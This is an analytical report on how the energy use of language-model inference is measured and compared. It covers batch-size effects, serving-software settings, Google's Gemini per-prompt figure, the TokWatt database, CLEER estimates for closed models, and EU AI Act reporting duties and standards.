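### Busy servers and single queries

The disagreement over batch size would matter less if handling one query at a time raised every model's energy use by the same factor. Single-query figures would then overstate the energy use of a busy service, but the models would still rank in the same order. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested this on a server with eight H100s. It replayed the prompt and answer lengths from a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark, one request at a time, and compared the results with normal serving.

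Handling requests one at a time cut the token generation rate 11-fold but power only 1.5-fold. Energy per token was on average 6.6 times as high as under normal load, ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times across the seven configurations and two benchmarks. Two models that use equal energy per token under normal load could therefore differ about sixfold when handling single requests. The study covers only one machine, and the factors depend on that machine's normal load, which was not always the most efficient setting.

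The AI Energy Score's results contain a likely example. SmolLM-1.7B has more than 12 times as many weights as SmolLM-135M but used only 5% more energy, 7.64 Wh against 7.28. Probably neither model keeps an H100 busy when handling one query at a time, so both figures largely reflect static power and software delays. When Pronk and Zhao sent 100 requests at once to seven models from one family, energy rose almost in proportion to the number of weights. The exception was a model with 410 million weights, which used about as much energy as one with a billion. The smaller model has more layers, and they have to run in sequence.

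Comparing absolute figures across the two leaderboards is even riskier. A reasoning answer from SmolLM3-3B took 12.8 Wh, or 46 kJ, in the AI Energy Score. Qwen 3 32B, with ten times as many weights, took 2.2 kJ in the ML.ENERGY study. The GPUs, questions, answer lengths, software and batch sizes all differ, and the published figures aren't enough to work out how much each contributes to the 21-fold gap.

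In 2025, Chung and colleagues described the rival benchmarks as complementary and designed for different purposes. They were harsher in their 2026 study, calling energy figures at batch size 1 inflated and unrepresentative. That criticism is fair for a popular chatbot, but not for a model run on someone's own computer, where queries normally come one at a time. A company with little traffic may also run closer to batch size 1 than to full server capacity.

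The AI Energy Score thus compares how much GPU energy models use on a fixed GPU when handling one query at a time. The ML.ENERGY Benchmark measures how much GPU energy an answer takes on a fully loaded server and identifies which settings would reduce it. An operator choosing a model for a busy service needs the ML.ENERGY results, because single-query measurements can rank the models in the wrong order for that use.

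Sasha Luccioni, who leads the AI Energy Score, has also studied batching. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) found in *Understanding Efficiency* that controlling when requests reach a server could cut the energy per request by a factor of up to 100. They conclude that efficiency depends on the entire serving system as well as the model.

### Serving software

Even with the model, GPU and requests fixed, the program that serves the model has dozens of settings. Zine, Coignion and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Detail*, tested three of them in vLLM:

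- **Attention kernel:** the low-level GPU program that relates each token to the earlier ones. They compared FlashAttention-2, FlashAttention-3 and FlashInfer.
- **Prefix caching:** keeping the results for the start of a prompt, so that the server can reuse them when another prompt starts the same way.
- **Chunked prefill:** splitting a long prompt into parts and reading them one at a time.

The group combined the 12 possible settings with five models and five tasks and ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 9,000 runs. They used A100 GPUs and measured the energy used by the GPU and the CPU.

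For the same model and task, median energy differed by up to 38.8% between settings. Repeated runs with identical settings varied by only about 4%, so chance cannot explain the largest differences. The exact percentages are less certain, because repeated runs would not reveal a constant sensor error and the A100's sensor misses much of the running time. FlashInfer often used the least energy, while FlashAttention-3 was often the fastest. Prefix caching usually saved energy, but it increased the smallest model's energy use on a set of coding conversations. Chunked prefill made almost no difference, because most prompts were too short to trigger it.

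The choice of model mattered more than any of these settings. In a programming test, Qwen 3 with 4 billion weights used 16.2 kJ and scored 0.62, while the 32-billion-weight version used at least 52.3 kJ and scored 0.65 to 0.66. Changing the attention kernel reduced the larger model's energy use by about 3%.

**Accuracy also changed,** which Zine's group did not expect, since these settings alter how the GPU does the calculation, not what it calculates. On questions about long documents, Qwen 3 4B scored 0.37 to 0.43 with FlashInfer and 0.20 to 0.35 with the other two kernels. The group suggest that the difference may be statistical noise, as they used only 30 of these questions and the model chooses its words partly at random. Or the kernels may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can occasionally change a word, after which the rest of the answer may diverge.

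Thirty repetitions should average out much of the randomness in the wording, and rounding should spoil about as many answers as it improves, so neither randomness nor rounding easily explains such a large gain in one direction. The group propose repeating the runs with fixed random seeds and comparing the model's calculations token by token. Until someone does this, an energy figure from one set-up and an accuracy score from another may not describe the same system.

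Software could also affect the AI Energy Score's older results. Its designers do not retest models at each update, because the GPU stays the same. If the software has changed since February 2025, some of the differences between old and new entries may come from the software rather than the models.

The choice of serving software can affect energy use as much as the settings do. Pronk and Zhao found hardly any difference in energy per request between four models of about 3 billion weights on vLLM. They contrast this with an earlier study by Argerich's group, which used Hugging Face's Transformers library and found that the best model of this size was 47% more efficient than the worst. The earlier study measured energy per token, so the software may not be the only reason the results differ.

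Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *TokenPowerBench*, a tool for comparisons of this kind. Operators can use it to measure how much energy their own model uses with their own machines and settings. It combines readings from the GPU, processor and memory with those from the server's built-in power sensors, so it needs no external meter, and it labels each reading as prefill or decode. The group tested more than 15 models, with up to 405 billion weights, on H100s.

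Llama 3's energy per token rose 7.3-fold between the models with 1 billion and 70 billion weights. That is much slower than the 70-fold growth in size, although the group describe it as faster. For the largest Llama model, using 8-bit numbers cut energy per token by about 30% under all three loads they tried.

Measuring the phases separately shows a trade-off between serving programs. vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM used 25 to 40% less energy per generated token than Transformers, the library that the AI Energy Score uses, but about three times as much during prefill. For a long answer, the energy saved during generation is many times the extra energy used in prefill. For a long prompt with an answer of only a few words, Transformers could use less energy overall.

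## The energy of one chatbot answer: Google's measurement and the TokWatt database

Anyone with a suitable GPU can measure the energy use of an open model, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on servers that outsiders cannot meter, so their energy figures have to come from the provider or from an estimate. Google has given the fullest account of a provider's own measurement. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, about as much as a 100 W television uses in nine seconds.

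### How Google measured a prompt

The Gemini app relies on several models. Some write the answers, and others classify prompts, decide which model should handle them or rank results. Elsworth's group listed all of these models and used Google's job records to find the machines that served each one. The calculation then had four steps:

1. They read each machine's power at its power supplies, separately for the accelerators and the host, and averaged it over each hour.
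2. They recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it was idle.
3. They multiplied power by time and by the site's PUE to get the model's total energy.
4. They divided this total by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

To split the total into parts, they used these formulas:

overhead = machine power × assigned time × (PUE − 1)

idle = idle power × idle time

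active machines = total − overhead − idle

They then divided the active part between accelerators and host in proportion to the power each drew.

Suppose a machine averages 2,000 W for an hour at a site with a PUE of 1.1. The total is 2,200 Wh, of which 200 Wh is overhead. If the machine was idle for 12 minutes at 1,000 W, another 200 Wh is idle energy. The machine used the remaining 1,800 Wh while active. If the accelerators used 70% of that, their share is 1,260 Wh and the host's is 540 Wh. If the machine served 10,000 prompts in that hour, each prompt used 0.22 Wh on average.

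The method needs no assumption about batch size or traffic, because the machines were serving real users. It gave the following results for the median prompt, in watt-hours:

| Part | All sites | Most efficient 10% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Facility overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **All parts** | **0.24** | **0.17** |

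Elsworth's group also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh (the top right cell of the table) to imitate a benchmark that measures only a busy accelerator. Counting only the accelerators reduces the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.7. Including only the most efficient sites reduces it further to 0.10 Wh, a factor of 1.4.

Google attributes the second reduction to busier machines. But it defined the most efficient sites as those that used the least energy per prompt, which could also favour sites that happened to receive short prompts. In its announcement, Google calls the 0.10 Wh figure optimistic and an underestimate.

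### The median and the missing mean

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the "median prompt" is the average energy per prompt for a single model. Google had only an average for each model because a machine processes many prompts together. It ranked the models by this average, counted prompts up the list until it reached half of the total, and reported the average for the model that served that middle prompt. The figure therefore doesn't show how energy use differs between long and short prompts to that model.

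Elsworth's group chose the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they involve many tokens or because they go to models running on underused machines. These prompts would raise the mean and make it vary over time.

However, a median calculated this way can also change abruptly. Suppose 55% of prompts go to a large model that averages 2 Wh and 45% to a small one that averages 0.2 Wh. The large model handles the middle prompt, so the median is 2 Wh, while the mean is 1.19 Wh. If 6% of all prompts then move to the small model, the median falls tenfold to 0.2 Wh, but the mean falls only to 1.08 Wh.

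This matters for Google's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. It does not publish each model's share of prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from the median prompt moving from one model to another. The claim also implies a median of about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh that the researcher Alex de Vries (now de Vries-Gao) estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023. Many people later considered his estimate too high.

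Critics object mainly to what Google left out. Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, argues that a median hides the prompts that use the most energy, and that Google could easily have published the mean and the range too. Joshi's complaint that Google's paper does not say in which direction the data are skewed is unfair, because the paper mentions a few very demanding prompts, which implies that the mean is higher than the median. According to PC Gamer, de Vries-Gao and Shaolei Ren, who studies the water use of AI, object that Google compared its median with their averages, which makes Gemini look better.

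In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton defends the median as a pragmatic choice but asks for percentiles and energy per token. Google's paper gives no token counts, so nobody can tell whether Gemini is more efficient than an open model such as Qwen 3 32B, whose average conversational answer took 0.026 Wh of GPU energy on a fully loaded B200. Axios points out in *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) that the measurement also excludes requests for images and video.

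Google responded to Ren in a statement quoted in ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI*, calling the research "flawed", but that dispute was about water. Its argument for using the median is the one in the paper. That argument justifies using a median to describe ordinary use, but it doesn't explain why Google left out the mean, which it could calculate from the same records by dividing the energy of all the models by the number of prompts. Researchers were still citing 0.24 Wh as Google's figure in November 2026, 18 months after the month it describes.

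### What OpenAI and Mistral disclosed

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. The post doesn't explain how the figure was obtained or what it covers. If it covers only the accelerators, the full total would be about 0.58 Wh by Google's proportions, rather than 0.34 Wh. "Average" could also mean either the mean or the median. The two companies' figures therefore can't be used to determine whether a ChatGPT query uses more energy than a Gemini prompt.

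The French company Mistral AI published a life-cycle assessment in July 2025, prepared with a consultancy and the French environmental agency. It reports that a 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant causes 1.14 g of carbon dioxide emissions, but it doesn't disclose the energy used. Calculating the energy requires knowing the emissions per kilowatt-hour. Google, for example, reports 2024 values for its own electricity of 345 g per kilowatt-hour for the local grids and 94 g after counting its clean-energy purchases. Dividing Mistral's 1.14 g by these values gives 3.3 and 12.1 Wh. Both estimates would be too high if some of the emissions came from manufacturing the hardware.

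### TokWatt and harmonisation

The TokWatt database is meant to make such figures comparable. Bahi began collecting them in late October 2026, and the first version contains 134 estimates from 13 sources. Each entry gives the task, the model, the method and where the figure appears in the source. It also records whether the estimate includes each of five components (accelerators, host, idle capacity, facility overhead and hardware manufacture) fully, partly, approximately or not at all, or whether this is unstated.

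The studies in these records rarely count the whole system. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 include the accelerators and 112 include the host, but only Google's full measurement counts idle capacity completely. Five of the estimates, including OpenAI's, have no stated boundary.

Harmonisation means adjusting published figures to a common measurement boundary. Bahi's boundary covers the server and the facility overhead but not idle machines or manufacture. Each estimate is multiplied by one of three factors:

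| What the source counts | Factor | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators but not the host | 1.72 | 3 |
| Accelerators and host, without facility overhead | 1.13 | 19 |
| Server and overhead or more, GPU energy already doubled to stand for the rest, or no stated boundary | 1 | 110 |

The factor of 1.13 is the median of four PUE values used in the sources. The factor of 1.72 comes from Google's measurement, in which the accelerators used 58% of the total energy (1 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 1.72).

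Google's two figures offer a way to test the procedure, because they describe the same service with different boundaries. The narrow figure becomes:

0.10 Wh × 1.72 = 0.17 Wh

The harmonised figure is still only about 72% of the 0.24 Wh that Google measured. Bahi explains that the narrow figure comes from well-used machines at the most efficient sites, and a boundary factor cannot correct for that. Google's breakdown supports this. At those sites, the four parts total 0.17 Wh, the same as the harmonised figure. Multiplying by the boundary factor therefore accounted for the missing parts almost exactly, and the remaining 0.07 Wh is the difference between the best sites and the average.

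The test is easier than it looks because the factor and both figures come from the same fleet. The GPU's share of power differs on other machines. Chung's group estimated that GPUs account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's provisioned power, which would give factors between 1.4 and 2. On the server that Peng's group used, the GPU drew only a third of the power, which would require a factor of three before adding any facility overhead.

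The factor also doesn't quite match Bahi's boundary, because Google's total includes idle machines, which the boundary excludes. Without them, the factor would be about 1.57 (0.22 ÷ 0.14), and the harmonised figure would be 0.16 Wh. This has little effect on the database as a whole, because only three estimates use the factor.

After harmonisation, the database's 33 estimates for a short chat answer still range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. The largest correction is a factor of 1.72, so differences in boundary can explain only a small part of that range. The estimates also describe different systems and use different methods. The lowest is for an open model with 8 billion weights, and the highest is de Vries-Gao's 2023 estimate, which used early assumptions about ChatGPT's hardware.

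### Five estimates that agree

The range narrows sharply when Bahi compares only the default models of ChatGPT and Gemini, plus generic systems of similar size, with the highest estimate 1.8 times the lowest. The five remaining estimates are 0.24 Wh from Google, about 0.3 Wh from the research group Epoch AI, 0.31 Wh from researchers at Microsoft, 0.34 Wh from OpenAI, and 0.42 Wh from an academic group led by Nidhal Jegham.

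The five figures that Bahi calls independent come from different organisations, but only Google's is a documented measurement. OpenAI's has no stated method, and the other three were calculated from assumptions about hardware, power and workload. Epoch AI, for instance, assumed that ChatGPT used about 100 billion weights for each token and ran on H100 GPUs. Modellers working from the same public information may make similar guesses, so their results can agree but all be too high or all too low.

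The five figures also measure slightly different things. Google and Microsoft give medians, while OpenAI gives an unspecified average. Google includes the energy used by idle machines, but it is unclear whether OpenAI does.

The agreement also depends on which systems count as comparable. Seven estimates meet Bahi's written rule for a short chat answer, and they differ by a factor of 4.0. The narrower comparison leaves out two of them, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both from Jegham's group. TokWatt uses the median of the seven, 0.34 Wh, as its reference value. OpenAI's figure is also 0.34 Wh and appears to be the middle one of the seven, so the reference value's measurement boundary would be unknown.

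Together, the five figures make 3 Wh unlikely for an ordinary answer in 2025, since even the highest is only a seventh of that. They are weak evidence about whether the true value is, say, 0.25 or 0.4 Wh.

Of the 134 estimates in the TokWatt database, 91 come from one study by Jegham's group, which modelled energy use from the speed of commercial services and assumptions about the hardware rather than measuring it. The database therefore contains less independent evidence than the number of estimates suggests. Ninety-four estimates fully include facility overhead, but if all of Jegham's do, as the study's use of PUE values suggests, only about three of those 94 come from other sources.

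The study's weight differs from task to task:

| Task | Reference value | Range | Estimates used | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 7 | 5 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 10 | 2 |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 3 | 2 |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 1 | 1 |
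| Developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 Wh | 2 | 2 |

Nine of the ten estimates for a reasoning answer come from Jegham's group. The reference value is the median of all ten, which limits the effect of one bad estimate but not of an error that most of them share. If the group's assumptions doubled its nine estimates, the reference value would roughly double too.

Bahi also recalculated seven of the reference values with other harmonisation factors, and none changed by more than 12%. The choice of factors therefore has little effect on the reference values, but this check doesn't test the estimates themselves.

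### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and change software. One user instruction can set off many calls to the model, and each call includes the earlier conversation, the files and the results so far, so the model has already processed most of the tokens. With prefix caching, the server can reuse its stored computations for these tokens, which takes much less energy than processing them again.

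TokWatt's figures for agents come from two analysts, Simon Couch and Zeke Hausfather, who multiplied the token counts in their own logs by estimates of energy per token. Couch assumes 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million tokens read from the cache.

Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens, processes 100,000 new ones and reads 2 million from the cache. On Couch's assumptions, the energy is:

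39 Wh (output) + 39 Wh (new input) + 78 Wh (cache) = 156 Wh

Half of this comes from the cache, and no provider discloses how much energy a cache read takes. Hausfather tries values from 1 to 25% of the energy for new input, which give totals from 86 to 273 Wh for the same task.

The two analysts' estimates for a longer coding session differ even more, at 41 and 600 Wh. TokWatt gives their midpoint, 321 Wh. Bahi describes the figures for agents as the least certain in the database.

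The estimates for coding agents also matter most when Bahi scales the figures up to a billion people, as an illustration and not a forecast of demand. If each person gave coding agents ten tasks and asked for twenty short answers a day, the average draw would be about 63 GW, close to the projected average for all the world's data centres in 2026. Nearly all of it comes from the single estimate of 150 Wh per task, and the range around that estimate would put the total between 25 and 122 GW.

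### Why a typical figure does not scale up

Total energy equals the number of requests multiplied by the mean energy per request. The median can't replace the mean in this calculation because it doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding requests use. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, use a computer model of an Australian university to estimate how large the error from using the median could be.

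The model first calculates the energy of single requests. It draws prompt and answer lengths at random for six kinds of task, from general chat to difficult problem-solving, and runs the resulting requests on simulated versions of four large models. It uses the published specifications of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs and adds allowances for the host, cooling, networking and spare machines. The median request uses 0.297 Wh, but the mean is 2.7 times as high, at 0.797 Wh. The 10% of requests that use the most energy account for 58% of the total.

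A second part of the model simulates a year at a university with 20,000 students. It covers three levels of use and includes the extra calls that AI agents make without a new prompt from the user. Multiplying the rounded request figures by the counts gives the last three rows:

| | 2026, current use | 2026, university-supported use | 2030, heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from users | 17.2 million | 32.1 million | 64.6 million |
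| All calls to the model | 19.4 million | 44.2 million | 140.2 million |
| **Modelled electricity** | **17.3 MWh** | **53.9 MWh** | **287.4 MWh** |
| Median × users' prompts | 5.1 MWh (29%) | 9.5 MWh (18%) | 19.2 MWh (7%) |
| Median × all calls | 5.8 MWh (33%) | 13.1 MWh (24%) | 41.6 MWh (14%) |
| Mean × all calls | 15.4 MWh (89%) | 35.2 MWh (65%) | 111.7 MWh (39%) |

A university that multiplied the median by the number of prompts its users sent would miss 70 to 93% of the modelled electricity. The true total would be 3.4 to 15 times the estimate. (A summary box in the paper gives a factor of two to six, which doesn't match these results.)

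Using the mean and counting every call solves most of the problem for current use, but not for 2030. The mean of 0.797 Wh is for the original mix of tasks, whereas many agent calls include thousands of extra tokens from documents and tools. In the 2030 scenario, the average call uses about 2 Wh, and agents account for 78% of the electricity. An institution would need the mean for its own mix of work, which a company-wide figure can't provide.

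The percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Garland and Heneghan assumed the mix of tasks and the number of agent calls rather than measuring them at a university, and their 2030 scenario assumes no gain in efficiency. Even for current use, the estimate ranges from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. Garland and Heneghan compared the model's speed predictions with 13 published benchmarks, and 12 were within a factor of two, but they had no measured energy data to test the model against.

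They call it reassuring that their median of 0.297 Wh is close to the companies' figures. However, that median includes reasoning and long documents. The median for general chat alone is 0.14 Wh, little more than half of Google's figure, so the match partly reflects the chosen mix of tasks.

The ratio of 2.7 between mean and median can still help check other comparisons. If it held for Gemini, Google's mean would be about 0.65 Wh. De Vries-Gao and Ren would then be right that using the median widened the gap with earlier estimates, but most of the gap to 3 Wh would remain. If OpenAI's 0.34 Wh is a mean, the same ratio would put its median at about 0.13 Wh, and the five estimates that agreed within a factor of 1.8 would differ by a factor of more than three.

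The same problem affects Bahi's estimate of the power that ChatGPT's answers require. The estimate multiplies TokWatt's 0.34 Wh by the billion messages a day that OpenAI reported in December 2024, which gives an average draw of 14 MW. If 0.34 Wh is closer to a median than a mean, this result is too low. If the mean is 2.7 times the median, the average draw would be 38 MW.

### CLEER: estimating closed models from open ones

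In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which estimates the energy use of closed models from measurements of open ones. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion weights. They varied the hardware, the batch size and how the work was divided between GPUs.

For each closed model, they find the open models with the most similar observed performance and estimate its energy per token from their measured power. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* applies these estimates to typical chat and coding sessions from public datasets. The totals include the host, idle capacity and facility overhead.

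The group report that the choice of model can change the energy a task uses by a factor of more than 30. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy, so price is not a reliable guide to energy use. With the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session. In TokWatt, an agent task uses 440 times as much energy as a chat answer, but the two ratios are not directly comparable because a chat session can contain many answers.

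The dashboard's settings affect how its figures compare with others. It assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so a model that writes long answers appears more efficient than it would be in use. The default PUE is 1.45, an average for US data centres, whereas Google reports 1.09 for its own. This default alone would make an estimate for Gemini a third higher than one using Google's figure.

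The group also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This finding and Google's 33-fold reduction could both be true despite the apparent conflict, because CLEER compares different models doing the same work, while Google's figure tracks a service whose models, traffic and machines all changed.

Agreement with the companies' figures would not validate CLEER's estimates, because the group calibrated them against those same figures. The estimates for Gemini depend even more on company disclosures. Gemini runs on Google's TPUs, whose power outsiders cannot measure, so the group started from the accelerator energy reported in Google's paper.

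The group could test the matching method on open models by leaving out one model's measurements, estimating its energy from its performance alone, and comparing the estimate with the measured value. Repeating this for every open model would show the method's typical error, but not whether closed models run in a similar way. If performance is judged by speed, for example, a service might be fast because it uses small batches, which raises the energy per token, or because it has newer chips, which may lower it.

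Only a provider can settle that, by publishing metered energy for a named model that was not used in the calibration. The provider would also need to report the number of input and output tokens, the hardware, the typical load and the measurement boundary. Sustainable AI Group says such measurements could directly replace its estimates.

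## Reporting rules: the EU AI Act, technical standards and current practice

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to record an energy figure for their models and give it to regulators on request. It does not require them to publish metered energy use, and it leaves most of the method for producing the figure to them.

### What providers must document

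Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. They must supply it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Two items bear on energy:

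- the computing resources used in training, such as the number of floating-point operations, and the training time
- the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model"

Under Annex XI, a provider that does not know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. The annex does not require metering, so a provider that never measures consumption can use this exception every time.

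White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* describes the duty as providing a "breakdown" of energy consumption, but a single total would satisfy the wording of Annex XI. The annex also sets no measurement boundary, instrument or functional unit, so any of the four figures for the invented job in the opening section, from 600 to 1,080 Wh, would meet its requirements.

It is also unclear whether the energy consumption "of the model" includes inference. The item appears in a list about how the provider developed the model, which suggests that it covers only training. An AI Office official quoted by Euronews (2024) described tracking training energy as "a starting point". However, the summary in MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operation.

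An estimate from computing resources can be far off. Patterson's group put the training of GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³ operations and 1,287 MWh. Someone who knew only the number of operations might borrow the energy per operation of Google's models from the same study, about 7.5 trillionths of a joule:

3.14 × 10²³ × 7.5 × 10⁻¹² J ≈ 2.36 × 10¹² J ≈ 654 MWh

The result is about half the original figure, because GPT-3 ran on less efficient hardware. A provider knows its own hardware, so its estimate should be more accurate, but a regulator who receives only the total cannot tell how accurate it is. *Measuring What Matters*, a review by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, found widespread reliance on such indirect estimates of training energy.

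Few people will see the energy figures. Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of information, defined in Annex XII of the EU AI Act, which includes the model's architecture and number of weights but not its energy consumption. These provisions give the public no right to either set of information.

According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), qualifying open-source models are exempt from the documentation measures unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Anyone with suitable hardware can measure the inference energy of an open model, but its training energy stays unknown unless the developer chooses to disclose it. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the Act's energy duties for AI companies "meager".

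### The search for an official method

Providers can meet their duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in July. Signatories commit to drawing up the documentation and keeping it current. The March draft included a standard form with separate sections for computing resources and energy consumption. A shared form makes figures easier to find, but they are comparable only if providers also measure them in the same way.

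*Article 53*, in the European Commission's official version of the text updated to July 2026, lets the Commission set "measurement and calculation methodologies" so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. It would do this through a delegated act, a detailed rule adopted under powers granted by the main law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object and can extend this by another three.

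In November 2024, Kilian Gross of the AI Office said at an event that the Commission would first find a method and then put it in a delegated act, Euronews reported. The Commission was still gathering evidence in April 2026, when it opened a consultation that ran until 15 May as part of a study it had commissioned on energy-efficient AI.

Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the questionnaire was for model developers, companies that use the models, and their suppliers. It asked what data they could obtain about energy use in training and inference, and which performance indicators were suitable. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, reports that the survey also tested whether a proposed approach would work in practice. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains that the answers will help shape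 a measurement framework and possibly a public label for energy and emissions. A label could give buyers information that the documentation does not.

When the consultation closed, providers had been under the duty for nine months without an official method.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to reduce the burden on companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used as safety components in certain products, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It does not delay the duty to document the energy consumption of general-purpose models, since it leaves the energy items in Annex XI unchanged. The Commission also keeps its power to set a method.

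The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The Commission had sought standards on energy, among other subjects. SDIA reports that in May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked European standards bodies for documents on reducing the resource use of high-risk systems and on developing general-purpose models efficiently.

### What the technical standards cover

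Several voluntary standards already deal with the environmental effects of AI. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026), published in May, describes their scope:

| Document | Status | Boundary | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Technical report to support future standards | Environmental aspects of an AI system's life cycle | Several possible metrics |
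| IEEE P7100 | Standard in development | Training and inference, including energy, water, carbon, materials and computing efficiency | kWh for energy; operations per job or per kWh for efficiency |
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135 | Standard method | Training and inference, with all energy and raw materials over the full life cycle | Categories of environmental impact |
| Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI | Specification from the Green Software Foundation | Training and inference, including electricity use and the manufacture of the hardware | Grams of carbon dioxide per functional unit |

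**ISO/IEC TR 20226** gives standards writers background and possible metrics, so following it does not ensure that two laboratories get the same result. The G7's entry for it is confusing because it describes a report on the whole life cycle but gives the scope as inference only. The entry also lists accuracy and error rates among the things monitored. Part of it may belong to a different document.

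**IEEE P7100**, which the engineering association IEEE is still developing, comes closest to a standard for measuring AI's electricity use. The draft includes methods for separating the energy of AI work from that of other programs on the same machines. Whether two laboratories' results would agree depends on how strictly the draft specifies that division. In the invented job, idle power accounts for 240 of the server's 900 Wh. If another program shared the server, one laboratory might attribute all 240 Wh to the neural network and another only half, giving totals of 900 and 780 Wh.

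The ITU and ETSI method is for life-cycle assessment, in which electricity is only one of many inputs. The assessor normally chooses the functional unit and decides how to divide the impact of making a server among the jobs it runs. Assuming that a server lasts three years rather than six doubles the manufacturing impact assigned to each hour of use. Two laboratories that measure the same electricity use could therefore publish different results.

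**SCI for AI** requires a functional unit, but its score measures carbon emissions. If one laboratory runs the 900 Wh job on a grid that emits 100 g of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and another runs it on a grid that emits 400 g, their electricity emissions are 90 g and 360 g. To compare energy use, a reader needs the kilowatt-hours used to calculate the score.

The overview also lists two regional documents. CEN/CLC/TR 18145 is a European technical report with guidelines and an inventory of measurement methods. AFNOR Spec 2314, from France's standards body, is a preliminary standard with calculation methods and advice on making verifiable claims.

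None of the G7's descriptions mentions a sampling interval, an approved instrument or a batch size. The full standards may be more specific, but their stated purpose is to define which impacts to count across many kinds of AI. MLPerf covers a much smaller set of systems, and its rules fix the workload and the meter, so they can produce comparable numbers.

### How researchers document their measurements

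In research papers, even the measuring tool is often missing. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, reviewed 123 studies that propose or test ways to save energy when running language models. They counted the metrics and tools that each study reports, and a study can appear in several rows:

| Reported in the study | Studies (of 123) |
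|---|---|
| Energy consumption | 61 |
| Power consumption | 57 |
| Energy per token | 24 |
| Energy per request | 18 |
| PUE, water use or similar | 5 |
| NVML | 28 |
| nvidia-smi | 15 |
| CodeCarbon | 11 |
| RAPL | 7 |
| External meter | 6 |
| No measuring tool named | 63 |

About half the studies (51%) name no tool, so readers cannot check whether the instrument was suitable or correct for its known faults. At most 42 studies, about a third, give energy per token or per request. Some studies also use "power" and "energy" interchangeably, so a reported saving in one may not be a saving in the other.

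The review does not count how many studies state a measurement boundary, but the tools they used give some indication of what they measured. RAPL and external meters, which can cover more than the GPU, appear in at most 13 studies. CodeCarbon, used in 11, is also meant to include the processor and memory. Only the five studies with facility-level measures such as PUE are likely to include the building's energy use.

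Masthan Ali's group give a misleading total when they write that 117 studies rely solely on software to monitor energy. That number is 123 minus the six studies with external meters, so it includes studies that named no tool. Only 60 studies named one, so the review's data support a count of at most 54 that rely on software alone.

The choice of studies may make reporting look worse than it is across the field. The group excluded papers that only benchmark or compare systems, which are more likely to describe their measurements carefully. Many of the included papers propose new chips, and their energy figures might come from circuit simulations. That would explain why some papers name no meter or power counter, although a simulation also needs to be described.

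Researchers working on very small devices use direct measurement more often. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (Almeida, Beserra and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 studies of machine learning on microcontrollers, sensors and similar hardware. Twelve measured current, voltage or power on the device, with instruments such as multimeters and current sensors. Others calculated energy from a formula, inferred it from running time or simulated it. Some did not report their method or described it unclearly.

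Twelve of 25 is a much larger share than the six of 123 in the language-model review, probably because a small circuit board is easy to connect to a meter. The search also favoured such studies, because the main search required the word "measurement". A supplementary search of one database without that word added only two papers.

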